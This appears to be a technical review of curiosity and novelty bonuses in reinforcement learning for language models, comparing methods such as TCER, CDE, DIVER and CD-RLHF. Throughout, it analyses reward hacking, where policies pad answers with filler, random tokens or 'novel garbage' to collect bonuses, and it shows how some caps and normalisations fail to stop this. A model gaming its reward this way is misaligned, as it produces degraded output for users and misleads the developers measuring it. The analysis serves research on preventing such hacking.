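### Rewarding likelihood produces trivial text

If unlikely text is often noise, a developer might reward likely text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in creative writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They trained a model on good writing, then continued with reinforcement learning, using that model's log-probability for each token as the reward. They found that the policy moved towards predictable, formulaic text, a failure they call triviality bias.

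In their proof, the expected reward at each position is a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The best policy therefore always chooses the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling them in those proportions gives an average reward of −1.03, compared with −0.69 for always choosing the first.

The proof leaves out the KL penalty, but including it changes little. For a one-token response, when the same model serves as reward and reference, the best policy raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 21, which makes the first token about 46,000 times as likely as the second.

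Likelihood also hardly distinguishes exceptional sentences from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues had three language models pick out the exceptional sentences in 10,000 texts. The plain likelihood reward averaged −1.11 for those sentences and −1.08 for the others, a tiny difference. Choosing the sentences with the highest reward recovered only 20.7% of the exceptional ones.

Their correction, TCER, compares the model trained on good writing, π_s, with the same model before that training, π_b. The reward for a token is

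log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^c · log(π_s / π_b)

The logarithm of the ratio is positive if training on good writing made the token more likely. The factor in front of it shrinks to zero for tokens that are almost certain. k and c are constants. TCER scored the exceptional sentences higher than the others (−0.80 against −0.93) and recovered 35.8% of them.

The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three writing tests. In all three, language models judged each response separately, so the scores don't measure variety between responses.

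| Training | Long texts | Open questions | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Good writing only | 83.1 | 73.7 | 63.1 |
| Then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 64.6 |
| Then TCER | 86.3 | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| Then TCER without the factor (1 − π_s)^c | 81.5 | 76.5 | 62.7 |
| Then TCER without the likelihood term | 76.2 | 70.8 | 60.1 |

The likelihood reward improved all three scores despite its bias toward predictable text. Removing the likelihood term, however, left the model worse than before reinforcement learning on all nine of the paper's writing scores.

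For example, suppose k = 2, c = 1, and training on good writing raised a vivid word's probability from 0.02 to 0.10 and a meaningless token's from one in ten million to one in a million. The correction alone gives the vivid word 2.9 and the meaningless token 4.6, because the token's probability rose by a larger factor. TCER adds a small constant to both probabilities to limit such ratios, but this only helps if the constant is large enough to mask the difference between the token's probabilities before and after training. With the likelihood term included, the vivid word scores 0.6 and the meaningless token −9.2.

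## Capping the bonus or changing what it rewards

Filters reject bad text that the novelty bonus encourages. Developers can also reduce the incentive to produce noise by capping the bonus or by rewarding a kind of novelty that random text mostly lacks.

### A cap tied to the task reward

Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), the method from Dai and colleagues, pays for average surprisal per token under the policy, which on its own would favour random tokens, at 10.8 nats each. It therefore limits this bonus, B, to a fraction of the task reward r:

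R = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

Here κ sets the cap, α scales the surprisal, and the weight ω changes during training. The main experiments use κ = 3 and α = 1, so the bonus can't exceed a third of the size of the task reward. A response reaches that cap at an average surprisal of 0.33 nats, and any further surprisal doesn't increase the bonus.

The table covers five invented responses with ω = 1. In CDE, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. The last column shows what would happen if wrong answers earned 0 instead.

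| Response | Average surprisal | Total, wrong = −1 | Total, wrong = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Correct, with noisy filler | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong, random tokens | 10.8 | −0.67 | 0 |

The cap prevents any wrong answer from outscoring a correct one. Without it, the random tokens would earn the highest reward, −1 + 10.8 = 9.8. If wrong answers earn 0 before the bonus, the cap is also 0, so only correct answers can earn a bonus.

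If wrong answers earn a negative task reward, the bonus can still train the model to produce random tokens. Dai and colleagues point out that the bonus can never turn a negative reward positive, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, not with zero. Suppose wrong answers earn −1 and all four responses in a group are wrong, with average surprisals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and, for a string of random tokens, 10.8. Their totals are −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.67. After normalisation, the random tokens have an advantage of +1.5 and the most confident mistake has −1.3, so training makes the random tokens more likely. If wrong answers earned 0, all four totals would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. A developer could easily overlook this choice, because ordinary GRPO behaves the same whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1.

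Dai and colleagues prove that, among wrong answers, their bonus makes training discourage the confident ones most, which they count as a benefit. It is one when the less confident answer is a sensible attempt, but the proof applies equally when that answer is gibberish.

The cap also doesn't stop noise inside correct answers. Three random tokens are enough to bring a 100-token solution that averages 0.1 nats per token up to the cap. A fourth would earn no extra bonus, so the cap is still an improvement on an unlimited bonus.

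Anyone reimplementing the method should use the formula in the paper's main text. The appendix writes the cap as κ · |r| and assumes κ is below 1. With κ = 3, that version would let random tokens earn −1 + 3 = 2, more than any correct answer with a surprisal below 1 earns in the table.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The bonus raised average accuracy on four tests from 48.2% to 50.6%, and the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%. They tracked accuracy, entropy and perplexity but did not measure how often the model wrote nonsense.

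Dai and colleagues found that correct answers started out with lower perplexity than wrong ones, and that this difference disappeared during training under plain GRPO but persisted with the bonus. They conclude that the model's confidence stayed a better guide to its correctness. However, the bonus also rewards surprising wrong answers, so some of the difference could come from noisier mistakes. Reading a sample of the wrong answers with the highest perplexity would help to determine whether it does.

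### Clipping and fading the bonus

DIVER, the method from Hu and colleagues that measures diversity by formulas or word sequences, limits the diversity bonus in three ways. It clips the diversity score at 0.65, multiplies it by a small weight that falls during training, and adds the result only for correct answers. With the paper's weight of 0.1, a correct answer gets a reward between 1 and 1.065, and a wrong one gets 0.

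The clip limits how much padding is worth adding. In the earlier example, twelve irrelevant formulas raised a solution's score from 25% to 81%. With the clip, the score reaches its maximum after five irrelevant formulas, and the other seven add nothing.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the small weight when every answer in a group is correct, so the weight protects less than it seems to. Reducing it gradually has no effect on such a group until it reaches zero.

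The paper's test for reward hacking, described earlier, suggests that the restriction to correct answers is mainly what prevents it. Changing the weight made little difference. Even at fairly large weights, Hu and colleagues saw only a slight loss of accuracy and no reward hacking.

The test for reward hacking tracked length and accuracy, neither of which would reveal a short irrelevant passage after a correct answer. A second experiment gives some indirect evidence against such filler. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large language model, to rank solutions by completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency. It ranked DIVER's solution first, sometimes tied with others, in 76.4% of cases, and obvious filler should have lowered the solution's relevance and efficiency. But DIVER's average accuracy was only 43.1%, against 40.7% to 41.8% for the three rival training methods, so such a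 lopsided ranking is probably due in large part to style.

DIVER's output was also less varied than that of one of those rivals, GRPO with a looser limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more likely. DIVER also loosens that limit, but the rival had no diversity bonus.

| | DIVER | GRPO with looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| Share of new formulas | 0.477 | 0.575 |
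| Embedding similarity | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Correct on one attempt | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| Solved within eight attempts | 60.8% | 57.4% |

The rival model's entropy rose late in training, so some of its extra variety may have been noise. If so, a developer choosing by diversity scores would have picked the worse model.

Hu and colleagues also tried scoring only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each response. The early dialogue system had similarly applied its surprisal term only to the first words of a reply. Since responses usually ran 1,600 to 1,800 tokens, this should have stopped filler at the end from earning a bonus. But accuracy fell further the less text they scored, apparently because much of the useful variety in long mathematics solutions comes late.

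The best evidence for fading a bonus comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared four schedules for ω.

| Schedule for the CDE bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus (plain GRPO) | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decrease | 48.7% |
| Cosine decrease | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

A constant bonus gave no improvement, and entropy kept fluctuating. The bonus also lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts on all three tests where the researchers measured it. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so a gap of half a point could be chance, but the order of the results fits the idea that a bonus first helps the policy find solutions and later hinders it. Removing the bonus may not remove the noise, because an outcome reward doesn't penalize a stray token that never changes the answer.

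### Exploring with one model and training another

A developer can train the final model without the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* uses two models that start from the same checkpoint. The explorer looks for unusual solutions, and the student learns from the best of them. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means outcome rewards.

The researchers train the explorer for 200 steps. A correct answer gets +1 plus λ times a novelty score, a wrong one gets −1, and responses close to the length limit lose up to 1. When they gave the bonus to all responses, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". This is the noisy-TV problem in text, though they give no measurements of it.

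The student receives the explorer's written solutions, not its weights. To be used, a solution must have the right final answer, finish within a token limit and contain no repetition loops. The researchers keep the shortest such solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. They train the student to imitate these and then give it 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the correctness reward alone.

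The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Explorer and student | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Four rounds with three explorers each | 51.8% | 83.0% |

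Every trained model used 300 steps of reinforcement learning in total, except for the longer DAPO run. In the last row, each student became the starting point for the next round, and λ fell from 0.75 to 0.25 over the four rounds. With a single explorer, this schedule beat a constant λ of 0.5 in every round, which agrees with the results for CDE.

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO hurt mathematics performance only slightly, but it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following to below those of the untrained model. A correctness gate can't prevent this, because a mathematics reward doesn't measure the model's other abilities. The student avoided this harm, though perhaps not entirely because of the separation, since it also changed less. It had 100 steps at a fifth of the learning rate, after brief training on the explorer's solutions, while DAPO with the bonus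 had 300 steps at the full rate.

### Why the student survives a large novelty weight

The researchers tried values of λ up to 2, and the student beat the untrained model even at the highest. This is unsurprising, because the student starts from undamaged weights, is given at most 500 of the explorer's solutions, all with correct answers, and then gets ordinary training that would improve the original model anyway. A poor explorer wastes computation but has few ways to leave the student worse than it started.

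Several weights passed the harder test of beating DAPO, and accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.5. The paper's appendix says the student doesn't inherit the damage from a large λ, while a caption in the main text says large values harm the student. Both can be true if a student at λ = 2 is better than the original model but worse than the best student. The measurements of variety on AIME 2024 support this explanation.

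| λ | Explorer, distinct-4 | Explorer, final answers per problem | Student, distinct-4 | Student, final answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.403 | 11.6 | 0.346 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 12.6 | 0.357 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.478 | 14.4 | 0.363 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 16.3 | 0.335 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 23.6 | 0.283 | 7.9 |

The original model scored 0.311 on distinct-4 and gave 8.9 different answers per problem. At λ = 2 the explorer was far more varied, but its student was less varied than the original model. Each problem has only one correct answer, so nearly all of the explorer's 23.6 different answers per problem must have been wrong, even though wrong answers earned no bonus. The student may have lost variety because an explorer that is often wrong leaves the filter with fewer problems to draw solutions from.

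The filter and the final reinforcement learning both seem necessary. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1%. A student trained on unfiltered solutions and then with reinforcement learning scored 49.8%, as did one trained on filtered solutions without reinforcement learning. Only the student trained with both did better than DAPO, at 52.8%. These results come from one small model and 30 problems, so they are suggestive at best. They also don't separate the effect of the novelty bonus from the benefit of imitating short, correct solutions. A comparison with an explorer trained with λ = 0 and put through the same filter would isolate the bonus.

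### Which noise reaches the student

The filter removes endless text, repeated phrases, and any nonsense that leads to a wrong answer. Choosing the shortest solution also helps remove filler. If the explorer solves a problem five times and adds an irrelevant passage to four of the solutions, the clean one is probably the shortest. If every correct solution contains filler, the student still gets some.

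Stray tokens can get through more easily, since one odd word barely changes a solution's length and doesn't change its answer. If 2% of the 500 solutions contain one, the student learns from ten such examples. The correctness reward in the last stage won't discourage stray tokens, just as it didn't remove the gibberish beside correct solutions in the earlier readability experiments.

The filter can also select reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. A few confused lines followed by a lucky guess may well be shorter than any real solution. The researchers measured how well each model's reasoning supported its final answers and found that the novelty bonus usually lowered this score, though by the last round the drop was small. They did not count stray tokens or filler.

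Separating the explorer from the student is harder in open-ended writing. Without an answer key, a developer would need a reward model to choose what the student imitates, and any gibberish that the reward model scored highly would become training data. The student still wouldn't inherit damage from the explorer's weights, but the quality of its examples would depend on the reward model.

### Prediction error on internal states

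The remaining guards change what counts as novel. A prediction-error bonus can use the internal vectors that a language model computes from a text. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces CD-RLHF, in which a small network takes the next token and the reference model's vector for the text so far, and predicts the vector for the text with that token added. The token's bonus increases with the network's prediction error.

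Although the next state involves no randomness, errors that don't indicate novelty can persist because the network is small and receives a single vector instead of the whole text.

Random tokens should score highly at first because they lead to internal states that are rare in ordinary text, and the network has had little training on those. CD-RLHF gives no bonus when the policy chooses its most likely token, on the reasoning that a position with only one plausible continuation isn't worth exploring. This leaves about 20% of tokens eligible. But the rule favors noise over ordinary text, because a random token is almost never the most likely one and so nearly always qualifies.

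CD-RLHF has to rely on other protections: a small weight on the bonus, a reward model that scores the complete response, and a KL penalty. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small model, to summarise online posts, the bonus raised a measure of distinct word sequences from 0.213 to 0.284, and the reward-model score rose from 0.90 to 0.95. Giving the bonus on every token produced about the same variety but lowered the score to 0.88.

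Those scores came from the same reward model that trained the policy, so it could have missed any fault it failed to penalise during training. The results on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten, are more reassuring. All four CD-RLHF models scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than their counterparts without the bonus. Neither test counts nonsense directly, and although widespread nonsense would almost certainly have lowered the MT-Bench grades, an occasional odd word might not have.

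CD-RLHF's main safeguard is that the bonus should fade as the network learns, but the way it rescales the errors may weaken this. It subtracts their mean and divides by their variance. If training reduces two tokens' errors from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.02 and 0.04, the rescaled values go from −10 and +10 to −100 and +100, so the bonus grows as the errors shrink. Dividing by the standard deviation would give −1 and +1 both times, so the bonus still wouldn't fade. If the code follows the printed formula, only a token's error relative to the others matters, and noise can keep its bonus for as long as it remains the hardest thing to predict.

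### Random networks and averaged text

The explorer in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* uses random network distillation, in which a network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network. The input is the explorer's internal vectors at three depths, averaged over the response's tokens.

Averaging should make long stretches of noise less novel. If the vectors for random tokens varied independently, the average over 100 of them would vary only a tenth as much as a single one, and the average over 10,000 only a hundredth as much. All long random responses would then give the network nearly the same input, so it could soon learn to predict them. This doesn't happen with television static when the agent sees the frames one at a time. Averaging also means that a single stray token barely changes the bonus for a long solution.

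Training was unstable when all responses received the bonus, so this protection, if it exists, wasn't enough. Real internal vectors aren't independent, because each one depends on the tokens before it. The network also takes only one training step for each policy update, so the policy might earn the bonus with one kind of garbage and move on to another before the first became familiar.

The researchers tried two other novelty scores in the explorer, one based on distance to similar solutions and one that rewards unusual directions among the internal vectors. The resulting students averaged 47.4% and 48.1%, compared with 48.9% for random network distillation. Since all the solutions had passed the same filter, the results don't show which score rewards noise least.

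The explorer also computes the bonus from each response without its prompt. The score can therefore reflect how unusual a text is but not whether it is relevant, so a fluent passage about an unfamiliar subject could raise it.

### Disagreement about the reward

Dai and colleagues have a second bonus that looks better suited to noise. In PPO, a network called the critic uses the text so far to predict the reward a response will receive. They give the critic several output heads, train each head on a different sample of the data, and use the standard deviation of the heads' predictions as the bonus. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this bonus behaves like one for rarely visited states.

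The critic only has to predict whether the answer will be right, not which random token comes next. Random strings vary endlessly, but nearly all earn the same reward. After enough examples, the heads should all predict that nonsense fails, so the bonus should disappear even for new strings.

The cap also works better here because it limits the bonus to a third of the size of the advantage instead of the reward. A token with an advantage of −0.6 can gain at most 0.2, so its total stays negative. The problem with groups of wrong answers can't arise in the same way.

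The average disagreement fell during training. It was higher on science questions, and on mathematics problems outside the training set, than on the training problems. A measure of unfamiliarity should behave this way, but an unfamiliar kind of nonsense might therefore also earn a bonus until the critic has learned about it. Average accuracy was 48.1% to 48.6% with 4, 8 or 16 heads, 46.6% with two heads, and 46.5% with ordinary PPO. Dai and colleagues didn't measure how the heads respond to random text, although feeding some to a trained critic would take little compute.

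### Rare strategies and rare answers

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) rewards rare solution strategies, using a judge model to group responses by strategy. Suppose the bonus is 1 divided by the size of a response's group, and that out of eight responses, five use algebra, two use geometry and one is gibberish. If the judge puts the gibberish in its own group, its bonus is 1, compared with 0.5 for each geometric solution and 0.2 for each algebraic one. Grouping by strategy alone therefore doesn't protect against nonsense. The judge would also have to reject nonsense, or put it all in one group, so that the bonus for each nonsense response would shrink as nonsense became more common.

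Grouping combined with a correctness gate has a clear advantage over embedding distance. An algebraic solution followed by a passage about powers of 5 is still an algebraic solution, so the filler adds no bonus if the judge ignores it. Rewording adds no bonus either. A policy could still output a statement that it will use a rare strategy and then carry out the usual one, and a judge that relied on the statement would reward it.

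Song and colleagues go further by counting only final answers, so filler, foreign words and reworded reasoning can't increase the bonus. If the answer checker groups all responses without an answer together, the bonus for plain gibberish soon shrinks. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of responses in the group so far, the hundredth such response earns 0.1.

Nonsense that ends in a new number still earns the full bonus. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, the whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the supply is practically unlimited when any expression is allowed. At λ = 2, the exploring model gave 23.6 different answers per problem and nearly all were wrong, so variety in answers can easily mislead. Song and colleagues leave the answer's tokens out of the policy update, but the policy may still learn reasoning that leads to unusual numbers.

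A count of answers can't distinguish methods. Two correct solutions to the same problem have the same answer, so an original solution earns no more than a routine one. The signal is therefore useful for finding a correct answer that the policy hasn't yet reached, but not for finding a second method of reaching a known answer. It also has no obvious equivalent for stories or advice.

### Rewarding learning progress on text

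Learning progress, Schmidhuber's proposed remedy for curious agents, rewards a drop in prediction error instead of the error itself. None of the methods in this section does that. CDE rewards current surprisal, CD-RLHF and random network distillation reward current error, and the bonus based on the critic's heads rewards their current disagreement.

The most direct way to use learning progress on text would be to measure a response's surprisal under a separate model, train that model on the response and reward the drop in surprisal. This would favour gibberish over ordinary answers, because gibberish has more surprisal to remove. With the earlier figures, a string of 100 random tokens starts at 15 nats per token, so memorising it lowers the total surprisal by 1,500 nats. An ordinary answer of the same length starts at 3 nats per token, so memorising it lowers the total by at most 300.

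A sounder version would train on some responses and measure the improvement on others. Learning one random string doesn't help to predict the next. The model could still learn that such strings use the whole vocabulary evenly, which would lower the surprisal from 15 to 10.8 nats per token. After that, further noise would earn no reward. Noise would therefore earn a burst of reward early in training, and a developer would need another guard, such as a correctness gate, until the burst had passed.

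This version may fail to reward a new method when it first appears, a problem that doesn't arise in a maze, where an agent can return to the same room. If only one response uses the method, training on the other responses may not help to predict it, or vice versa, so its measured progress could be close to zero, as it is for noise. The bonus would start to favour the method only after the policy had already found it several times.

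Rewarding learning progress wouldn't prevent filler either. The invented second problems about Bobby followed a regular pattern, so a model could get steadily better at predicting them. It could also learn facts about octopuses. Schmidhuber accepted rewards for irrelevant knowledge, but someone who asked for one tip for falling asleep doesn't benefit from the model learning about octopuses.
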